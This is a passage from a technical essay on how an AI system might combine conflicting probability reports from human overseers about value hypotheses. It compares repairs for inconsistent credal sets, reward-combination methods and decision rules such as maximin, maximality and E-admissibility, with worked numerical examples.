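One response is to limit how strong a report may be. With three hypotheses, the system could accept only minimums, and none above 1/3. Reports could then never conflict, since (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would satisfy all of them. But Act 2 is better than Act 1 under that distribution, so no evidence from any number of overseers could establish that Act 1 is better. Every limit that rules out conflict completely has this kind of drawback. If all combinations of permitted reports are consistent, the version of Helly's theorem for infinitely many closed, bounded sets implies that at least one distribution belongs to every permitted report,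 so whoever sets the limit has chosen a distribution that no overseer can exclude.

A milder limit is to give each report slightly less than full trust. In Troffaes's model, trusting a single expert to degree 0.9 means mixing nine parts of the expert's opinion with one part complete ignorance. A report that fairness has probability zero then becomes a report that it has probability at most 0.1, and a minimum of 0.4 for autonomy becomes 0.36. The discount affects extreme reports most, and an overseer can't offset it by exaggerating a report of zero, because no lower probability is possible. She can still exaggerate moderate reports, for example by reporting a minimum of 0.5 to get an effective minimum of 0.45. Two overseers who report minimums of 0.9 for different hypotheses will also still conflict after the discount.

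The system could also require another overseer to confirm a zero probability before it removes a hypothesis. This prevents one person from eliminating fairness on a whim, but it also delays or overrules the first person to see that a hypothesis is indefensible.

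## What can be done when no distribution satisfies every report?

In the conflicting example, the minimums of 0.4 for autonomy, 0.3 for welfare and 0.4 for fairness add up to 1.1, so intersecting the reports leaves no distribution. The system could instead combine the reports by a different rule, weaken or correct them, trust some overseers more than others, or ask the overseers again. The choice matters because one repair allows any probability of autonomy from 0 to 1, while another fixes it at 0.367.

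### Switching to the convex hull

The simplest solution is to intersect the reports when they are compatible and take their convex hull when they are not. According to *A generalization of the conjunction rule for aggregating contradictory sources of information* (Bronevich, 2015), intersection is appropriate when every source is reliable, and the hull is appropriate when at least one is. So if at least one of the three overseers is right, the hull contains the right distribution.

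In the example, that is all it does, because the hull is again the whole triangle.

Troffaes objects that this repair is unstable. Suppose the fairness overseer had said "at least 0.30". The minimums would then add up to exactly 1, and the only distribution left would be (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If she had said 0.31, just 0.01 more, the intersection would be empty and the system would switch to the vacuous set, which represents complete ignorance.

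The result can also depend on the order of the reports if the system combines them as they arrive. Suppose it starts with the autonomy and welfare reports, which are compatible and together cap the probability of autonomy at 0.7. The fairness report then conflicts with that result, and the hull of the two keeps the cap at 0.7. If the system starts with welfare and fairness instead, the autonomy report arrives last, and the hull allows autonomy to have probability 1. This violates de Cooman and Troffaes's requirement that order shouldn't matter, so the system would have to wait for all the reports before switching to the hull.

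Gajdos and Vergnaud point out in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* that a range of 1/4 to 3/4 can come from experts who make precise but sharply conflicting predictions, or from experts who all report that same range. A system that keeps only the hull can't tell a dispute from shared uncertainty, and a dispute is a reason to ask more questions.

### Keeping the maximal compatible groups

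A less drastic repair is to look for groups of reports that are compatible, intersect the reports within each group, and unite the results. According to Bronevich, Destercke and Antoine (2013) base a rule on this idea, combining sources by intersection where they agree and by union where they conflict. The system needs only the maximal groups, those that no other report could join without causing a conflict. In the example these are the three pairs:

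| Group | Corners of the intersection | Probability of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and welfare | (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Autonomy and fairness | (0.6, 0, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Welfare and fairness | (0, 0.6, 0.4), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 0 to 0.3 |

The three small triangles cover 22% of the full triangle, but together they don't form a convex set. Adding the mixtures needed to make the set convex raises its share to 60% and allows autonomy any probability from 0 to 0.7. The value of Act 1 then ranges from 1.6 to 7.6, and that of Act 2 from 3.2 to 8. These ranges are still wide, but the set at least excludes certainty in any one hypothesis.

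This repair works well if exactly one report is wrong, because the correct reports then form a maximal group and the right distribution is kept. If two reports are wrong, the right distribution may be lost, because a wrong report can be grouped with a correct one and their intersection excludes it.

It is nearly as unstable as switching to the hull. Raising the fairness minimum from 0.30 to 0.31 changes the probability of autonomy from exactly 0.4 to a range of 0 to 0.7.

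This approach also ignores how many overseers are in each group. If ninety-nine overseers put autonomy at 0.4 or more and one puts it at 0.3 or less, there are two maximal groups, and the lone overseer's group counts as much as the other. The system could keep only the groups with the most members, at the risk of discarding the one person who was right. Finally, there can be very many groups. If ten pairs of overseers each disagree about a different question, the system can side with either member of each pair, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maximal groups.

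### Weakening the reports until they fit

The overseers may all be slightly overconfident, in which case the system could lower every minimum by the same amount until they sum to 1. The three minimums sum to 1.1, so each falls by 1/30, and the only distribution that meets the new ones is about (0.367, 0.267, 0.367). The system could also multiply each minimum by 10/11, which leaves one distribution, about (0.364, 0.273, 0.364).

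Both versions are stable. For example, raising the fairness minimum from 0.30 to 0.31 and then lowering all three minimums equally changes the resulting distribution only slightly, from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to about (0.397, 0.297, 0.307).

The answer is strangely exact. When the fairness overseer said 0.2 and nobody disagreed, the system was left with a triangle of distributions. Now that the overseers contradict each other, it is left with only one, because it weakens the reports only until their sets touch, and here they touch at a single point. It would then rank Act 2 first at 5.23, asking again second at 5.2 and Act 1 last at 5.13, although no overseer said anything that precise.

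The system could keep lowering the minimums after the sets first share a distribution. Lowering each minimum by 0.1, for example, gives minimums of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 and a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for autonomy. But the reports don't determine how much further to lower them.

The result can also depend on how the reports are worded. "Autonomy has at least 0.4" means the same as "welfare and fairness together have at most 0.6". If the overseers had all stated caps like this, the system could multiply the caps (0.6, 0.7 and 0.6) by 20/19 to make them consistent, which gives about (0.368, 0.263, 0.368), a third answer from the same three opinions. The differences are small here, but the problem is worse for statements about acts, because their bounds are in units of utility. Taking 1/30 off "Act 2 is worth at least 5" is a much smaller concession than taking 1/30 off a probability.

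### Correcting the judgements by the smallest change

Weakening the reports equally is one way to spread a correction across them. More generally, the system can look for the compatible judgements closest to the stated ones, which requires a measure of distance. *An Efficient Probabilistic Merging Procedure Applied to Statistical Matching* (Baioletti and Capotorti, 2017) uses the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and finds the corrections by mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The paper applies this method to statistical matching, where separate sets of observations share only some variables and can lead to inconsistent estimates.

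In the example, the minimums have to fall by 0.1 in total, and the L1 distance is the same however the overseers share the reduction. The closest corrections therefore form a triangle with corners (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). At each corner, one overseer's minimum falls by the full 0.1. Across the triangle, autonomy has a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, Act 1 is worth 4.6 to 5.6, and Act 2 is worth 4.8 to 5.6.

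This correction is stable, and it seems better than a single point because the width of the triangle equals the size of the conflict, so a worse conflict leaves the system less certain. With a fairness minimum of 0.31, autonomy ranges only from 0.39 to 0.40.

Measuring distance by the sum of squared changes again gives the single point (0.367, 0.267, 0.367), since it favours many small changes over a few large ones. Relative entropy, which compares probabilities by their ratios, gives the version with every minimum multiplied by 10/11. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, propose another measure, for imprecise conditional probabilities. A system's designers would have to justify counting one kind of change as smaller than another, and it is hard to see what about human values would settle that.

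One advantage of correcting reports by distance is that people can skip questions, because a missing answer adds nothing to the total distance. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* points out that linear averaging requires each expert to give coherent forecasts and answer every query, and that human judges may do neither.

Unlike an intersection, this method depends on how many overseers make the same judgement. Suppose two more people had said that autonomy has a probability of at least 0.4. Lowering the autonomy minimum would then change three judgements, so the corrections with the smallest total change keep it at 0.4 and lower only the minimums for welfare and fairness. That is reasonable if the three people reached their views separately, but not if they all read the same article.

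An overseer could exploit this by restating her report in different terms. If the fairness overseer adds that autonomy and welfare together have a probability of at most 0.6, she adds no new information, but the penalty for overruling her doubles. The system can prevent this by merging equivalent statements from the same person before it measures anything.

If the likely cause is a typing error, changing one judgement a lot makes more sense than changing all of them a little. *A L1 Minimization Optimal Corrective Explanation Procedure for Probabilistic Databases* (2020) adapts Baioletti and Capotorti's method to alter as few judgements as possible. In the example, changing any one of the three minimums is enough. The method produces a short list of judgements that may be wrong, and someone else has to find out which one is. *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic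 data sets* (2022), by the same authors, extends the approach to conditional probabilities, which would cover statements such as "if autonomy is wrong, welfare is probably right".

### Weighting compatible groups by trust

None of these repairs uses what the system may know about the overseers. Troffaes developed his second-order model to use this kind of knowledge. It is second-order because it describes uncertainty about whose uncertainty to adopt. Each expert has a lower and an upper trust, which bound the probability that the hypothetical representative expert's credal set lies inside that expert's set.

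That sounds as if the system would have to consider every possible representative expert, and there are infinitely many. Troffaes proves that it only has to consider the compatible groups of real experts, including the empty group, which stands for complete ignorance. The lower expectation of a reward X is

the minimum of the sum over all compatible groups J of α(J) × E_J(X)

where E_J(X) is the lower expectation of X under the intersection of group J's reports, and α(J) is the weight on that group. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For each expert, the total weight on groups whose intersection lies inside that expert's set must be between the expert's lower and upper trust. The upper expectation comes from maximising the same sum, with upper expectations in place of lower ones.

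In the example, no compatible group has more than two members, so the trust in the three overseers can add up to at most 2. If the system trusts them equally, its trust in each can be at most 2/3. It reaches 2/3 only by giving each pair a weight of 1/3. The lower probability of autonomy is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.27, and the upper probability is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53. Act 1 is worth 3.7 to 6.4, and Act 2 is worth 4.4 to 6.5.

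In Troffaes's model, the system accepts two reports in full, drops the third, and averages over the three ways of doing so. The result is the same as making each overseer's minimum 2/3 as large. Weakening the reports required a factor of only 10/11, because it allowed all three to be slightly wrong.

The model becomes useful when trust is unequal. If the welfare overseer is known to be reliable, the system can give her a trust of 1 and the others 1/2 each. The minimum for welfare then stays at 0.3, while the minimums for autonomy and fairness fall to 0.2.

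Troffaes returns to his hydrogen example, in which the second and third experts disagree about the atom's average energy and the first is compatible with either of them. He gives the first a trust between 0.3 and 0.5, the second between 0.4 and 0.6, and the third between 0.5 and 1. The average energy then lies between −6.92 and −0.22 electronvolts. It is lowest when the third expert, who guarantees at least −0.24, has the minimum weight of one half and the other half goes to groups that allow the lowest energy of all, −13.6. The average of −0.24 and −13.6 is −6.92. The range is wide because the experts said so little, and the model can't remove imprecision that all of them share.

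Averaging is also a special case of the model. If every pair of experts conflicts, the trust levels can add up to no more than 1, and the result is a weighted average of their opinions, with any leftover weight on complete ignorance. For example, if three overseers each report a different exact distribution and each has a trust of 1/3, the result is the equal average of the three distributions. The highest trust consistent with the reports measures how badly they conflict.

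Whether the model is stable depends on how the system sets the trust levels. If it fixes them at 2/3 in advance, raising the fairness minimum from 0.30 to 0.31 hardly changes anything, but the system also discounts reports that don't conflict. If it always uses the highest equal trust possible, the level falls from 1 to 2/3 as soon as the conflict appears, and autonomy jumps from exactly 0.4 to a range of about 0.27 to 0.59.

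It is harder to decide where the trust levels should come from. Without outcomes to check the overseers' judgements against, the levels would rest on somebody's opinion of the overseers. Computation is also a limit, because the number of compatible groups can grow exponentially with the number of overseers. Some trust levels are also inconsistent with each other. For example, a trust of 0.9 in each of the three overseers adds up to 2.7, so whoever set those levels would have to revise them.

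### Recording the contradiction

Another approach is to leave the contradiction unresolved and record its size. In Bronevich and Rozenberg's generalised credal sets, each distribution comes with a number for the share of the probability on which the sources contradict each other.

For exact reports, that share is the measure of conflict described earlier. The reports (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) had a conflict of 0.2, so the combined opinion keeps the smaller number in each position, (0.2, 0.2, 0.4), and records the remaining 0.2 as contradiction.

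When the reports are sets, overseers can reduce the contradiction by choosing distributions that are close together. The closest that the three overseers can get is:

| Overseer | Autonomy | Welfare | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy overseer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Welfare overseer | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Fairness overseer | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Shared by all | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The shared numbers add up to 0.95, so the least possible contradiction is 0.05. The full generalised credal set also includes entries with more contradiction. The system still combines reports by intersecting their sets, but the intersection is never empty. Bronevich and Rozenberg (2018) generalise natural extension to these sets. In *The contradiction between belief functions* (2019), they study how to measure and correct contradictions between belief functions. They count belief functions as contradictory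 exactly when the corresponding credal sets don't intersect.

Bronevich decides how the contradictory share, 0.05, should count in an act's value by starting from the logical principle that anything follows from a contradiction. A lower expectation therefore counts this share at the act's best payoff, and an upper expectation counts it at the worst. For the entry with the least contradiction, Act 1 has a lower expectation of 3.5 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 5.4 and an upper expectation of 3.5 + 1.4 + 0 = 4.9. A system that used these as prices would buy at 5.4 and sell at 4.9, so it would again face a sure loss.

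That is a reasonable record of what the overseers jointly said, but a bad basis for action. A cautious system could treat the 0.05 as ignorance and allow it to be assigned to any hypothesis. Autonomy would then have a probability between 0.35 and 0.40, and Act 1 would be worth between 4.9 and 5.4. But this is a further decision, and the resulting set is narrow given that the overseers contradict each other.

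Some overseers won't give any numbers. The theory of belief models, the general framework that Bradley uses, also covers ranking functions, which grade how surprising each possibility would be, and plain statements. Suppose one overseer says that autonomy or welfare is right, another says autonomy is wrong, and a third says welfare is wrong. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together are not. We can still keep the maximal compatible groups, which here are the three pairs. The first and second statements point to welfare, the first and third to autonomy, and the second and third to fairness, so uniting the pairs rules nothing out. Repairs that only sort reports into compatible groups therefore work for statements without numbers, but repairs that adjust the numbers, such as lowering every report by 1/30, do not.

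### Going back to the overseers

All these repairs treat the reports as final. Troffaes also mentions consensus methods, in which experts interact before anyone combines their opinions. In the example, the system could show the three overseers that their minimums add up to 1.1 and ask each what they would change. If the fairness overseer had meant 0.2, she would notice the mistake, and the system would recover the small triangle that the compatible reports allowed.

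No calculation could have recovered the right distribution. Suppose it is (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), which satisfies the autonomy and welfare reports. Lowering the minimums, making the smallest L1 change and using a trust of 2/3 all give fairness more than 0.2, so they exclude it. The hull and the maximal groups include it, but they also include most or all of the triangle.

When overseers discuss their reports, they may converge because one of them is senior or stubborn, and the system would then treat deference as agreement. It could reduce this risk by collecting the revised reports privately and asking for the reason behind each change. Some disagreements will remain however long the overseers talk, so the system also needs a rule for when to stop asking for revisions.

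Meanwhile, a patient may be waiting for a decision. Holding off has consequences of its own, and its value of 5.2 in the running example is only an assumption in the table. The system needs something useful to do that doesn't accidentally settle the dispute.

### Conflicting reward functions

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies a version of this problem with reward functions, which score the states an agent can bring about. The agent has learnt two conflicting reward functions for the same person. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. At least one of the learning methods must have modelled her badly.

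The usual Bayesian approach multiplies the likelihoods from the two sources. When the sources conflict, every candidate reward function is very unlikely according to at least one of them, so the products are all tiny, and rescaling them to add up to 1 will probably give a meaningless distribution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to fall back on a broader distribution instead. They use a single distribution over reward functions rather than a credal set, but their aim is the same as in the repairs above.

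They assume that a reward function is a weighted sum of features, and propose four requirements for the combined distribution:

- It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. Suppose one source implies that Alice cares mostly about the price of a flight and the other that she cares mostly about its length. One would choose a nine-hour flight for $1 and the other a one-hour flight for $9. If she weighs a dollar and an hour equally, she would prefer five hours for $2, which neither source recommends.
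- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should too.
- The behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally likely.

The paper's main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the two reward functions through the behaviour they produce instead of averaging their weights. It simulates a set of trajectories, with a random share from an agent that follows the first reward function and the rest from an agent that follows the second. It then infers a single reward function that would explain the whole set. Repeating both steps builds up a distribution over reward functions. Following any reward function in this distribution is provably at least as good, as measured by the true reward, as following the worse of the two sources. A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents whose reward functions take some weights from each source.

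No method they tested satisfies all four requirements, and they argue that some of these requirements unavoidably conflict. A method that relies more on what the two sources agree about offers less protection if both are wrong.

They tested seven methods in a small simulated kitchen. An agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and none of these steps is reversible. The agent protects its options as follows. Let Q_r(a) be the total future reward it could still collect after action a if r is the true reward function, and let Q_r(∅) be the same for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

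Impact(a) = the average over r of max(Q_r(∅) − Q_r(a), 0)

so only losses count. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward minus λ times this penalty, where λ sets how cautious it is. Earlier methods penalised any plan that would have a large impact. This one applies the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action, so it can start on an ambitious plan and stop just before it would destroy an option.

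In one test, one source gave cake a weight of 3, the other gave toast a weight of 3, and both gave pasta a weight of 1. MIRD-IF kept the flour, because both high weights might be mistakes, in which case the person wants pasta. MIRD made dough, because each source led to either cake or toast. Which behavior is correct depends on how trustworthy the sources are.

In another test, one source rewarded only toast and the other only cake, with cake weighted at 0.01 to 0.7 times as much as toast. Adding the reward functions always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor toast just because its reward was larger. Most often they made dough and then stopped, but sometimes they did nothing.

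A method can also be too cautious. One that assumed normally distributed errors did not bake a cake even when both sources favoured it. It estimated cake's weight at about 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a substantial probability that the person disliked cake.

These results come from a toy environment with five random seeds, two sources and known dynamics. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test how well the agent could learn by asking questions. For a system with conflicting overseers, the most useful idea may be to take steps that both sides can accept, such as making dough, until it has to choose between them.

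*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also considers combining sources of data, but ones that complement each other, which is closer to intersecting compatible reports than to resolving a conflict. It proves that if neither of two sources is more informative than the other, the pair leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either does alone. It adds that most sources seem to leave similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment, and suggests collecting data from several environments.

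### Which repair suits which conflict

The next table compares the repairs as the fairness overseer's minimum rises. The reports are barely compatible at a minimum of 0.30 and conflict slightly at 0.31.

| Repair | Autonomy at 0.30 | Autonomy at 0.31 | Autonomy at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Maximal groups, with mixtures | 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Equal lowering | 0.4 | 0.397 | 0.367 |
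| Smallest L1 change | 0.4 | 0.39 to 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fixed trust of 2/3 each | 0.27 to 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.53 |
| Least contradiction, treated as ignorance | 0.4 | 0.395 to 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.40 |

The repairs that protect best against a badly mistaken report are the unstable ones, because the system has to consider dropping the whole report, and doing so changes a lot even when the conflict is tiny. The repairs that change smoothly assume that a small conflict means small errors. Fixed trust is stable and fairly cautious, but it gives up information even when the reports agree.

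If only one report is mistaken, the best repair is to ask the person who gave it. If that isn't possible, keeping the maximal groups of consistent reports is the safest choice that still rules something out. If the overseers are all a little overconfident, the smallest L1 change is more sensible, and the width of the resulting set at least reflects how much they disagree.

Neither approach works well when overseers have different evidence. They need to share that evidence instead. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the first overseer's evidence still favours autonomy by four to one, but the second's favours welfare by sixteen to one rather than four to one, and she reports "welfare, at least 0.9". Someone with both pieces of evidence would give autonomy a probability of 0.2. Lowering the two minimums, 0.75 and 0.9, by the same amount gives autonomy 0.425. The smallest L1 change gives autonomy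 a range of 0.1 to 0.75, which contains 0.2 but leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

If the people giving the reports understood the scale differently, or the list of hypotheses is incomplete, adjusting the probabilities doesn't fix the problem. Recording the contradiction provides a useful warning because it stays visible until somebody investigates, but its size doesn't indicate how probable a missing hypothesis is.

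When the overseers disagree because their values differ, a repair determines how much influence each one has. Using the hull gives no overseer priority, but it often leaves the system with little guidance. Trust levels can produce a more definite answer, but they no longer measure how likely each overseer is to be right. A trust of 1 for the welfare overseer and 1/2 for each of the others would give her values more weight than theirs, and whoever set those numbers should justify them to the other two.

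## How should a system act on a set of distributions?

Even when the reports are consistent, the system still has to get from a set of distributions to one action. In the running example, minimums of 0.4 for autonomy, 0.3 for welfare and 0.2 for fairness leave a small triangle of distributions. At its corners, the three options are worth:

| Distribution (a, w, f) | Act 1 | Act 2 | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
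| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Act 1 is best at the first corner and Act 2 at the other two, so "choose the highest expected value" gives no single answer. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules that extend expected value to sets of distributions. All three rules pick the option with the highest expected value when the set contains only one distribution, but they can disagree when it contains more, as they do in this case.

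### Three rules, three answers

Maximin picks the action with the highest lower expectation. The lowest values in the table are 4.8 for Act 1, 5.0 for Act 2 and 5.2 for asking again, so maximin asks again. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, likens the rule to playing against an opponent who chooses the distribution after seeing the action. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, also chooses by worst-case expectation.)

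Maximality permits an action unless some other action is better under every distribution in the set. Compared with asking again, Act 1 is 0.6 better at the first corner and 0.4 worse at the second, while Act 2 is 0.2 worse at the first and 0.6 better at the second. Act 1 is therefore better than Act 2 at the first corner and worse at the second. Since no option beats another at both corners, maximality permits all three.

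E-admissibility permits an action only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Act 1 and Act 2 both qualify. Asking again does not, because one of the two acts is worth more than its 5.2 under every distribution. The sum of one third of Act 1's value and two thirds of Act 2's is 5.27, 5.47 and 5.27 at the three corners, so this weighted average is at least 5.27 throughout the triangle, and the better act is always worth at least as much as the average. Act 1 is best in about 40% of the triangle's area and Act 2 in the other 60%.

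A system that used only the triangle's midpoint, about (0.433, 0.333, 0.233), would choose Act 2, which has a value of 5.37 there, compared with 5.27 for Act 1 and 5.2 for asking.

The rules often disagree, as they do about asking again. Troffaes gives an example with six decisions whose payoffs depend on a coin with a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.70. Maximin selects a sure payoff of 2.35. E-admissibility excludes it because, at every probability in that range, some other decision has an expected payoff of at least 2.4. Maximality permits the sure payoff and three other decisions. Troffaes proves that every maximin choice and every E-admissible choice is also maximal, so maximality is the most permissive of the three rules.

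Maximality can also take the most computation. For n options, it may require n² − n linear programs, one for each ordered pair, which is 999,000 for a thousand options. E-admissibility requires only n, though each is larger. Troffaes suggests a quick first pass that discards every option whose upper expectation is below some other option's lower expectation, since neither rule would permit those options.

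#### Choosing at random

The system can also turn the average that ruled out asking again into an action by randomising. If it carries out Act 1 with probability 1/3 and Act 2 with probability 2/3, the expected value is at least 5.27 under every distribution. This lottery has a higher expected value than asking again under every distribution, so maximality also excludes asking once the system may randomise. Troffaes shows that maximality and E-admissibility always coincide when every random mixture of the options is available. Maximin would also switch to the lottery, since no other mixture guarantees as high an expected value.

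However, the lottery guarantees 5.27 only if the system commits to the result beforehand. A system that applies maximin again after drawing Act 1 will abandon the draw and ask again, because Act 1's lower expectation is 4.8 and asking again still guarantees 5.2. People may also object to a system that decides by lottery whether to stop a patient's treatment, and the utilities in the table don't include that objection. If designers rule out lotteries for this reason, asking again remains permissible under maximality, though it is still never the best option.

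### How the treatment of conflict changes the choice

When the fairness overseer reports a minimum of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the reports conflict, and the action depends on which repair the system used:

| Repair | Lower expectation of Act 1 | Lower expectation of Act 2 | Maximin | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lowering | 5.13 | 5.23 | Act 2 | Act 2 |
| Least contradiction, treated as ignorance | 4.9 | 5.05 | Ask again | All three |
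| Smallest L1 change | 4.6 | 4.8 | Ask again | All three |
| Fixed trust of 2/3 each | 3.7 | 4.4 | Ask again | All three |
| Maximal groups, with mixtures | 1.6 | 3.2 | Ask again | All three |
| Convex hull | 0 | 2 | Ask again | All three |

Maximality permits the same options as E-admissibility in every row.

Lowering the minimums by equal amounts leaves a single distribution, so all the rules select Act 2. Its lead over asking again is only 0.03, and small changes to the repair change that lead. Multiplying the minimums by 10/11 instead raises it to 0.07. If the overseers had stated their opinions as caps, scaling the caps would have cut it to 0.01.

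A maximin system that repairs conflicts by equal lowering is also cautious in the wrong case. It asks again while the three overseers' reports are compatible, but stops asking and continues the treatment once they contradict each other. To make the system careful when people disagree, a designer would have to choose a repair that leaves more than one distribution in the set, or require one option to lead by a minimum margin before the system acts.

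The convex hull has the opposite fault. It expands to the whole triangle at the slightest conflict, so raising the fairness minimum from 0.30 to 0.31 switches maximin from Act 2 to asking again.

One row of the table depends on whether the set includes mixtures. Adding them never changes the set's lower expectations, so it never affects maximin or maximality, but it can affect E-admissibility. In each of the three small triangles from the maximal groups, one of the acts always beats asking again. Asking is best only under some of the added mixtures, such as (0.24, 0.12, 0.64), which none of the three compatible groups allows. Under that distribution, Act 1 is worth 4.96 and Act 2 is worth 4.88. So the designers of a system that uses E-admissibility have to decide whether they agree with Levi that mixtures are possible ways to resolve a conflict.

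### Maximin and remote distributions

Under maximin, only the worst distribution for each action counts, however odd it is. In the consistent example, Act 2 beats asking again in five sixths of the small triangle, by as much as 0.6, and loses in the remaining sixth, by at most 0.2. These fractions are areas, not probabilities, but they give an idea of how small a part of the set determines the choice. Maximin favors asking again because of the region around the corner where all of the leftover 0.1 goes to autonomy.

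The effect is extreme when the set is wide. With the convex hull, Act 2's lower expectation is 2, its utility if autonomy is certain to be right. If continuing the treatment were worth 1,000 under welfare instead of 10, the lower expectation would still be 2, and a system using maximin would still ask again.

One remedy is to ignore distributions that have too little support. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes such a rule, proposed by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. Each distribution has a degree of reliability, and the rule applies maximin only to the distributions that are reliable enough. The overseers' reports contain neither the degrees of reliability nor the cut-off, so somebody has to supply them.

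A better reply, at least when the set is an intersection, is that a remote distribution stays in the set only if no overseer rules it out. If it is too far-fetched to influence the decision, an overseer should be willing to rule it out, and one report is enough to do so. If no overseer does, the problem is in the reports, not in maximin. This reply fails for the convex hull, where a single overseer who rules nothing out can keep every remote distribution in the set and so keep a maximin system asking forever.

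Maximin also responds differently to new reports. Troffaes points out that under maximality and E-admissibility, a smaller set never permits an option that the larger set excluded, so an extra consistent report can remove permitted options but not add any. Maximin can switch to an option it had passed over. When the hundredth overseer said that autonomy has a probability of at least 0.48, E-admissibility went from permitting both acts to permitting only Act 1, while maximin switched from asking again to Act 1. This makes a maximin system harder to predict while reports are still coming in, though it isn't irrational.

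### Maximality and permissiveness

With the vacuous set, maximality excludes an option only if some other option is at least as good under every value hypothesis and better under at least one. (This is slightly stricter about ties than the definition above.) If a system has thousands of possible actions, the rule will permit nearly all of them, including some that most people would consider terrible, because almost any action serves somebody's values better than the alternatives do.

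A general complaint about sets of distributions is that they leave too many options unranked. The *Imprecise Probabilities* article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a feature, because the purpose of using sets is to leave open what the evidence doesn't settle.

That is a good reply for a theory of rational belief, but it is less satisfactory for a machine, which has to do something. If the designers specify only maximality, the remaining choice will depend on some accident of the software, perhaps the order in which it lists the options. They need a second step, and the result depends on which rule they apply first. Applying maximin to the options that maximality permits always gives the same answer as maximin alone, because every maximin choice is maximal. Applying it to the E-admissible options gives Act 2 in the consistent example, since 5.0 is higher than 4.8. According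 to Elga, Levi's own theory also requires an option to be E-admissible, and then adds conditions that depend on the person's value judgements.

The system could also show the permitted options to a person and let them choose. Maximality suits this well because it removes an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set. Asking a person works less well if a thousand options remain or nobody is available to choose.

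Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* sets out properties that distinguish rules like these. For an AI system, the first properties to consider seem to be how predictable a rule's choices are when new reports arrive and how many options it leaves.

### Sequences of permitted choices

Elga's main argument is that no rule for sets of distributions handles a series of choices properly. Let H be some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, to which someone gives a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. They will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and they know this in advance:

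- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

Bet A's expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50 and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10, so refusing each bet seems permissible. But accepting both gains $5 whatever happens, so someone who refuses both is certain to end up $5 worse off. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities.

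The same thing can happen with values. In the consistent example, autonomy has a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose a hospital's system considers two policy changes. The first gains 5.6 units if autonomy is right and loses 4.4 otherwise. The second loses 5.4 if autonomy is right and gains 4.6 otherwise. Each has an expected value between −0.4 and 0.6, so maximality and E-admissibility permit the system to reject each one, and maximin requires it to. Yet adopting both would gain 0.2 whichever value hypothesis is right.

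Elga considers several ways out and rejects them all:

- The system could use the middle of its range. For the range from 0.1 to 0.8 that means betting as if the probability were 0.45, so a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it is too vague for an exact price.
- Each choice could narrow the range. Refusing Bet A would raise the lower end to 0.6, which makes Bet B attractive. But refusing a bet on rain is not evidence about rain. A system that worked this way would come to believe that people value autonomy because it had acted as if they did.
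- The person could form a plan when they refuse Bet A and stick to it, or judge the whole sequence and not only its parts. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money faces the same consequences from Bet B whether or not they were offered Bet A before, so rationality can't require different choices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports later objections to Elga's argument. Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, showed in 2014 that a certain kind of rule for sets forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele found that the rule has counterintuitive results in other problems. They defend the rules that permit refusing both, and argue that Elga's reasoning would also prove that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

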